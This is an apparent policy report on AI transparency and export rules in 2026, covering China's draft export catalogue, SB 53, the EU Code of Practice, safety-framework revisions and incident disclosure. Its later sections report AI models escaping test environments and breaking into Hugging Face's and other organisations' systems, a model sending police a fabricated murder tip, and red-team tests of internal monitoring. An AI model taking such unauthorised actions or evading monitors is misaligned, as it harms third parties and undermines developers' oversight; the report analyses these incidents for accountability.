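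A company must decide for itself whether its technology is on China's draft list of technologies whose export it plans to ban or restrict. It then registers the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also asks about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-weight releases. This is the first revision of the export catalogue to require registration while its additions are still a draft, so officials will know much more about what companies export by the time they settle the final list.

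DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first AI developers publicly known to have registered. MiniMax said on 23 October that it had registered for the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, but the National Law Review explains that registration is only a filing. Registration shows that the companies informed the government, and perhaps that officials were happy to publicise it, but not that anyone judged the models safe.

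The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue in the following three weeks. On 20 November, Akin still described the additions as proposed, as did Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. Registration remains compulsory until the final version takes effect. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

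### Which Chinese models pass each threshold?

China has adopted the same compute threshold as the American states, but none of its released models appears to reach it. ChinaTalk, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOPs as of October 2026. That is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of the American one.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
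|---|---|---|
| **10^25 FLOPs** | EU | The largest, at around 2 × 10^25 |
| **10^26 FLOPs** | California, New York, Illinois; proposed in China | None known |
| **Two trillion parameters** | Proposed in China | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| **Global top ten** | Proposed in China | Unclear; probably several |

The American frontier laws therefore don't cover these Chinese models, no matter how capable they are or how many Americans use them. The EU's AI Act presumes that the largest ones pose systemic risk if their developers offer them in the EU. Publishing the weights wouldn't free a developer from the Act's requirements, because its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

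The two-trillion-parameter test covers models that a compute test misses. Many Chinese developers save computing power with a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOPs per active parameter per token. If Alibaba trained the model on 35 trillion tokens, an invented but plausible number, training would have taken 6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would have needed about 5 × 10^26.

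The number of models over two trillion parameters will probably grow quickly. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai already have models near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters.

### Would companies publish early or stay below the threshold?

A company that publishes its weights before the final catalogue takes effect has to register but doesn't need a licence. Once the catalogue takes effect, those weights are already public and fall outside the rules. ChinaTalk therefore argues that companies have a reason to rush out any models that would exceed the thresholds.

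DeepSeek may have responded to this incentive. Four days after the announcement, it published DeepInfer, software that makes AI models run more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the draft, because it supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the most-used model on the platform OpenRouter at the time. But nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the company had planned to publish DeepInfer that week anyway.

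The advantage of hurrying is also temporary, because it applies only to models that are almost ready, and a developer that releases a new model every few months will soon need a licence for the next one. If automatic approval takes ten working days, few companies would release a model before finishing their tests just to avoid it. They would have a much stronger reason to hurry if they expected officials to refuse.

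A company could avoid the two-trillion-parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion. But a good model of that size may still rank in the top ten for something, so the company could give up some capability and still need a licence. Alibaba's plans for much larger models suggest that it doesn't consider the threshold worth avoiding.

Read literally, the draft's ranking test could encourage developers to release a model's weights on the first day, before outsiders have had time to evaluate it. The test applies at the time of export, when a newly published model with fewer than two trillion parameters might not have a ranking. If the developer first offers the model online for a month and it reaches the top ten, publishing the weights would then require a licence. The ministries could remove this problem by counting private test results or allowing a short period for evaluation.

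A company can also avoid the licence by keeping its weights private and selling access online. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model this way, and Ding and Anderson count the decision as one of the industry's responses to the draft. But according to Transpacifica, Alibaba had already kept its best model closed by April 2026, apparently for commercial reasons. The draft may have encouraged that choice, but Alibaba could well have made it without the draft.

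The reductions in cyber capability look more like an effect of government pressure, though not necessarily of the announcement alone. Ministries had been working on the proposal since the first half of the year and had consulted companies, so developers could have started preparing before October. As written, the draft exempts public material, including otherwise prohibited technology, which gives companies a reason to publish early. Tencent and Moonshot instead weakened their models' offensive abilities before release. They may have worried more about how officials would react than about the wording of the exemption, or they may have decided that the models were too dangerous to publish unchanged.

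## Have companies disclosed more since disclosure became law?

Companies now give EU officials information that they didn't have to give anyone two years ago, and their safety frameworks contain more commitments. But they have weakened many of their earlier commitments. Leading developers such as OpenAI and Google still hadn't published a summary of their training data months after EU law began to require one.

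### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship models. It has 100 one-point indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover how people use it. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing how much compute its final training run used, and another for disclosing its risk thresholds.

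The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports from public information. Companies also had a chance to clarify their practices and improve their disclosures.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
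| **October 2023** | 10 | 37 | Public information that the researchers collected |
| **May 2024** | 14 | 58 | Reports from all the companies |
| **December 2025** | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies; public information on six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, in which researchers asked companies for reports. In those reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The rise was the largest the index has recorded, and it came when the EU's disclosure duties didn't apply yet and California had no such law.

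The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the indicators. They made several of them harder to satisfy, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so a company could lose points without disclosing less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney also joined the index for the first time, and the published figures imply that they averaged about 22 points. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49.

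Some of the decline was real, though. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the compute, energy and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but disclosed none of these in 2025.

The 2025 edition of the index came too early to measure the effect of the new laws. It scored models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). All the scored models came out before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect only after the index appeared. The December 2025 edition still seems to be the latest, but a 2026 edition with the same indicators would allow a much better comparison.

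Even then, the index would be an imperfect test of SB 53. Only ten of the index's indicators are in its groups on risks and safeguards. A developer could fully comply with SB 53 and still get a low score, because the law doesn't require it to disclose its training data, its energy use or how many people use its models.

### Do companies that signed the Code disclose more?

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher in 2025 than companies that hadn't signed, and American companies scored slightly higher than others. Both gaps come mostly from information about how people use the models, such as usage policies.

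American companies' lead depends on IBM. Wan and colleagues' figures imply an average score of about 43 for the nine American companies and 36 for the four others. Without IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the index's history, the American average is also about 36.

The signatories' lead doesn't show that the Code made them more open. A company that already publishes a lot has less to lose by signing, so the more open companies may have been more likely to sign. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also scored higher, whether or not a law required them to disclose. Most of the paperwork the Code requires goes to the AI Office, so companies had little reason under the Code to improve their public usage policies.

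Following the same companies over time is a better test. Between 2024 and 2025, the scores of five signatories fell: Amazon's by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14 and Mistral's by 37. Meta, which refused to sign, lost 29 points, but one non-signatory is too few for a proper comparison. Mistral's fall may be partly because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

### What frameworks promised before SB 53

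Safety frameworks are a more direct test, because SB 53 and the Code both require them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

The researchers used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

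Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and such a framework would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most described major decisions, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several companies measured the risk from their own models relative to competitors' models, so if every company relaxed its standards together, each could still claim to have kept its promise.

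The study shows that frameworks were already vague before SB 53 made them enforceable, so if a company's 2026 framework is vague, the law isn't necessarily the cause. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it promises. Low scores are also unsurprising, because the standards came from industries with decades of practice.

### What changed in 2026

Zhu studied framework revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and recorded which ones the companies kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds the company.

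Six of the revisions date from before 2026 and six from 2026. Adding up Zhu's figures for each group gives the following totals:

| | Six revisions before 2026 | Six revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitments in the earlier versions** | 274 | 262 |
| **Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere** | 113 (41%) | 117 (45%) |
| **Strengthened** | 32 (12%) | 45 (17%) |
| **New commitments** | 52 | 121 |

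Companies added more than twice as many commitments in the 2026 revisions as in earlier ones. Meta added 57 of them, but the total is higher than before even without Meta. Zhu warns that the count of nine for Naver, a South Korean company, is too high because only a summary of its earlier framework survives.

So the frameworks gained content, but the number of companies with one seems to have stayed at twelve.

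SB 53 probably explains some of the new commitments, because it prescribes the topics that a framework must cover. The Code does too, so their effects are hard to separate for most companies. But Meta didn't sign the Code, so SB 53 is a more likely reason for its additions, although Meta also has to comply with the AI Act itself. Companies may also have added commitments because their models had become more capable.

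The clearest product of SB 53 is still Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Its list of changes describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so readers can't check the company's account of the changes against the old text.

### Which changes do companies announce?

SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list them. For example, a company could drop a promise of four weeks of outside testing and explain that, based on experience, it has made its testing rules more flexible. This may satisfy the law, but readers would have to compare the old and new frameworks to find out that the company had dropped the four-week promise.

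Zhu's results suggest that such omissions are common. Companies published some explanation of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly announced 140 of these changes, mentioned only the general subject of another 134, and didn't mention the remaining 118. Readers therefore couldn't identify 64% of the changes from the companies' explanations, or 30% if mentioning the general subject counts as enough.

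By the strict standard, companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate research and development, such as to double the 2020–2024 rate. It later replaced that figure with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", but its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu doesn't infer that companies hide such changes on purpose, since the employees who write the announcements may just be more interested in what is new.

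SB 53's duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have led companies to announce more of them. Under the strict standard, companies failed to announce 60% of the changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. With so few revisions, the increase could easily be chance, but a large improvement would probably have been visible.

xAI published no explanation of any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes. This doesn't prove that xAI broke SB 53, because the law doesn't define a material modification and Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments.

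Zhu's percentages are uncertain by at least a few points. AI models coded the changes first, Zhu reviewed part of their work, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes matched closely on which commitments had changed, but less closely on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. In a sample where Zhu's strict rate was 58%, two other models' coding gave rates of 52% and 55%.

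Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change to their frameworks and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old framework would also meet this duty. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its main framework, but it didn't publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0, which made 86 material changes. Anthropic's explanation of that revision doesn't mention, for instance, that the company dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

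The Code is somewhat stricter than SB 53 because it requires a company to explain how its framework changed as well as why. The AI Office also receives each update, so it can compare the old and new versions even if the company's explanation is vague.

### Are model reports more informative?

It is harder to tell whether model reports have improved. The leading developers already published system cards before 2026, so their continuing to publish them is weak evidence that the law had an effect. Counting reports wouldn't help much either, because a company that releases twice as many models will probably publish twice as many reports.

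Wan and colleagues' results can serve as a baseline for the content of these reports. In 2025, companies usually published evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model may score well on questions it has already seen. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, so a company can comply without filling either gap. No comparable study of the 2026 reports seems to exist yet.

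### Training-data summaries before enforcement

EU rules have required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce this for the first year. We can therefore compare what developers disclose when there is no penalty with what they disclose once officials can enforce the same duty.

Small developers did better than large ones during that year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed five summaries. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and from Swiss AI, which makes the open model Apertus. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. As of March 2026, the researchers had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. According to Bertuzzi (2026), an AI Office official said that month that some smaller providers had been forthcoming,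 while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the summary.

This is probably because the largest companies have more to lose from the disclosure itself. Rivals could learn how they built their models, and copyright holders could use the summary to decide whether to sue. Anthropic has already paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. The work involved can't explain the pattern, because the largest companies could do it most easily. The pattern fits Verrecchia's prediction that companies disclose less when disclosure would harm them more, even though this law required them to disclose.

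### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A note on the legal website Mondaq gives 29 August, but this can't be right, because Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

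The office asked two sets of questions. The first, about safety, went to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, it asked how these companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office hadn't contacted every developer because it was already in close discussions with some of them.

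The second set of information requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these companies either hadn't published the training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

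The Commission didn't name any of the companies at first. On 1 September it said only that it had written to more than 30, and a spokesman declined to discuss its contacts with developers over recent incidents, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine. It can also fine a company for a misleading answer.

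By early November, the companies had answered the safety questions and the AI Office was analysing their replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the office still lacked an overall picture.

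These exchanges almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the AI Act. The office had also been receiving information through informal talks since 2025, and the Commission describes such talks as its "first tool of choice". But the public hasn't seen the replies, and it isn't clear how many of the 30 or more companies have since published a training-data summary. If many of them do so in the coming months, enforcement will be the most likely reason, because the duty to publish one has applied since 2025.

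### A higher minimum or emptier documents?

Supporters of disclosure laws expect them to raise the minimum that companies disclose. In the 2025 index, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that, before these laws, reputation gave companies some reason to avoid looking worse than their rivals but less reason to do much better. The 121 new commitments in the 2026 frameworks are the best evidence so far that the minimum has risen.

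The opposite worry, that lawyers will remove anything specific enough to break once a framework is enforceable, does not seem to have come true on a large scale. The share of earlier commitments that companies weakened, removed or moved rose only from 41% before 2026 to 45% in 2026, and the share they strengthened rose by about as much. Some of the best examples of lost detail also predate SB 53. OpenAI, for instance, had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access, but in April 2025 it replaced this with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its discretion.

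Version 3.0 of Anthropic's main framework no longer contains its commitments on security audits, which Anthropic moved into its compliance framework, the document it wrote for SB 53 and similar laws. The change could look like a retreat, because Anthropic didn't explain in the version 3.0 announcement where the commitments had gone. But if it had moved them because of legal risk, it would have made more sense to keep them out of the compliance framework.

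Zhu's totals can't settle the question because they weight every commitment equally. A new promise to review the framework once a year offsets the loss of a promise to stop training a dangerous model, so a framework could gain many routine commitments and still become weaker overall. Scoring the 2026 frameworks against Stelling and colleagues' 65 weighted criteria would be a better test, since a company would get little credit for promises that don't improve how it manages risk.

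## Do companies keep their published promises and report incidents?

Companies added many commitments to their safety frameworks in 2026, but nobody outside the companies systematically checks whether they keep them. Most of what the public knows comes from a few disputes, incidents the companies disclosed, and reviewers they let in.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Before SB 53, a company that broke a safety promise in the United States risked little more than bad publicity. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model report and published a short one on 16 April. In between, a Google product director told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the report would follow once the model was generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the pledge it made at Seoul. Google told TIME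 that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

In the Seoul text, companies promised public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so the text doesn't settle the argument. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its transparency report no later than the day it deploys the model. The law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still try calling a release experimental. That would be hard to defend if the general public was already using the model.

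### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model to be treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced safeguards that included automated monitoring and a program that limits advanced abilities to trusted users. These safeguards protect mainly against people who misuse the model.

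The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put a second kind of safeguard, which protects against the model itself, in place before release. OpenAI's framework requires such safeguards for models with High cyber capability, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). If the group is right, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore SB 53.

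OpenAI answered that a model needs these extra safeguards only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in testing. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the model report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report clarified what the company had meant.

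This defence is fairly weak, because OpenAI wouldn't have needed to clarify the second condition if the framework had clearly contained it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

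OpenAI was cautious about one uncertainty in GPT-5.3-Codex's capabilities but not about another. It acknowledged in its model report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that the model fell short. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

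Any penalty depends on California's attorney general, whose office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have announced any action over the release since then. It may have decided that OpenAI complied, or it may still be investigating. Until it acts or explains its position, other developers don't know whether they can interpret an unclear promise in their own favor.

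In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, which raised the more serious question of whether OpenAI had broken its promise to have safeguards for "Critical" models during development, even before release. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the head of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion. Outsiders know too little about the model to settle the matter, and SB 53 doesn't let them demand the test results.

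A company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. Calvin criticised Anthropic for giving up its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. In a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei listed costly things the company had done for safety, including holding back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until it had stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's defence of the framework changes as a need for flexibility. Delaying Mythos probably cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, but outsiders can't hold a company to a sacrifice it chooses to make the way they could hold it to a written commitment.

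### Who learned about the incidents of 2026?

The break-in at Hugging Face led other developers to look for similar cases. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It published them on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

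In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a January case that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the software had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

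California's law may not have required a report on any of these break-ins. If nobody is injured, the law requires a report only if a model deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI's incident might meet that test, depending on how its models escaped. New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force. The EU's Code of Practice fits these incidents better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody gets hurt.

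The European Commission has said that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed it about their incidents before publishing them. This is some evidence that the EU's rules gave officials earlier information, since both companies have signed the Code. But the Commission didn't say how many days after discovering the incidents the companies notified it, so outsiders can't tell whether they met the Code's deadline. Anthropic also told the White House and the affected organisations about incidents, which suggests that it would have told some people even without the Code.

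A company can report an incident on time and still mislead readers about its cause. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from that letter, and by 31 August it was attributing the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. A legislator who read only the letter would have worried much more about how companies set up their tests than about the models.

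### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites. In one case, its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

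The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| **18 July** | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| **28 September** | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| **7 October** | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| **9 October** | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice what had happened and another nine to tell the police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic had also stopped the testing process responsible and added a check for future tests.

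None of the state laws would have made this faster. A false tip isn't a critical safety incident, and Haiku 4.5 may be too small to count as a frontier model. Even if the tip had qualified, the deadlines would have started only once Anthropic learned of it. The first 72 days would not have counted, and the next nine would have been within California's limit but over New York's. Starting the deadline at discovery also gives a company more time to report if it is careless about detecting incidents.

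Officials could partly correct this by publishing how long each company takes to detect its incidents. Incident reports already include the date of the incident, so the states would mostly need to add the date of discovery. California could then include typical detection times in its annual summaries without naming companies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also argues that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent.

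### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can find problems that neither a framework nor an incident report would reveal. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of 15 July. It gave METR a fuller internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument that the models wouldn't cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic didn't intend.

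Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public report, and these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still concluded that risk was low, but for different reasons. Models are becoming more capable, and a company that relies on its models' limits to keep risk low will need better monitoring once those limits disappear.

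Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments didn't change the reviewers' conclusions. The review is critical enough to suggest that Anthropic didn't use its veto as a threat, but readers can't know about reviews that a company has vetoed.

Four METR researchers had much better access for a second review, published in November. They spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended on anything redacted.

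This time Anthropic used its right to redact. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company removed the most important evidence for a related finding, that AI development at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research. That is the cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model, and it's a reasonable concern. But because of the redaction, the public has to rely on METR's judgment for one of the most consequential claims about AI this year.

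METR's record gives some grounds for trust. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. The August search for transcripts is further evidence that outside reviewers help, since Anthropic found the January incident only because it was preparing material for METR. But METR can do this work only while companies cooperate. Anthropic has promised "employee-like" access to six METR staff, an arrangement Mother Jones contrasts with the far stricter independence standards for bank examiners. Illinois will at least require large developers to have outside audits.

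### The cost of being open

Companies that disclose incidents also give regulators and plaintiffs information to use against them. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that it asked for marketing materials, presumably to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's action became public. A nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, a case the company called completely without merit.

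The evidence that the FTC is punishing openness is mixed. Its inquiry began in the summer, and OpenAI couldn't have kept the Hugging Face incident secret for long, because the victim was another company. Anthropic's case is more troubling, because its first three break-ins came to light when it searched its own records, and it might have avoided some of this scrutiny by not looking.

Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. In this invented example, disclosing it would cost $10 million in legal work and lost sales. Hiding it would cost nothing unless the incident came out later, and then the scandal and penalties would cost $40 million. If the company cares only about money, it will disclose the incident only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%.

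Legal protection for reports would lower the cost of disclosure. If it halved that cost to $5 million, the company would disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above 12.5%. In American aviation, for example, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The confidentiality that SB 53 gives incident reports is weaker protection, because it doesn't stop the FTC from demanding the company's own files.

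A similar rule for AI could protect a company that searches for incidents and promptly reports what it finds from fines based on that report. It shouldn't protect the company from victims' claims or from penalties for lying to customers. Otherwise a developer could cause serious damage, file a report and owe nothing. The rule would also need to require a reasonable search, because even with this protection a company would lose more by reporting an incident than by never finding it.

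Whistleblower protection gives a company less reason to hope that an incident will stay hidden, because employees can more safely report what they see. But the protection has to cover what employees are worried about. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and then said publicly that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people needed to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. An employee with a general complaint that safety reviews are rushed may not qualify for California's special protection, and might reasonably decide to resign before speaking.

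### What should companies disclose about internal use?

Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests or other internal work, so better reports on released products would have done little to reveal them. Companies also use models internally that are not available to the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 in mid-July. Anthropic could evidently acknowledge this model without revealing how it works.

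Neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies in much detail what a company should report about internal use. Charnock and colleagues propose a list. They focus on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training code or testing other models, even if the public can use the same models. Some of their suggestions are:

| Subject | What the company would disclose |
|---|---|
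| **Capabilities** | Scores on tests of AI research ability; how the model differs from public ones; its share of the computing power used to run models internally |
| **Use** | Its tasks; how long it works without human direction; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| **Safeguards** | How the company monitors the model; whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring |
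| **Governance** | Who has access; which uses the company prohibits; how it responds to worrying behavior |

Some of these details could do harm if made public. A description of the monitoring might help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Developers might hurry if they learned that a rival had moved much of its computing power to internal research, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers. They suggest updating the test scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

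The events of 2026 suggest that disclosure should start with safeguards. A company could publish how many serious monitoring failures it found in the last quarter, how long they took to detect and whether outsiders had tested the system, all without helping an attacker much. Outside tests are feasible, since METR staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, and in October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, so all four have already shown that they can share some of this information with an outsider.

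These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies' legal commitments on internal use may be much weaker. Calvin argues that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. A company might satisfy SB 53's requirement to cover internal use by just describing its current approach. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could relax its internal safeguards without breaking a specific promise that California could enforce.

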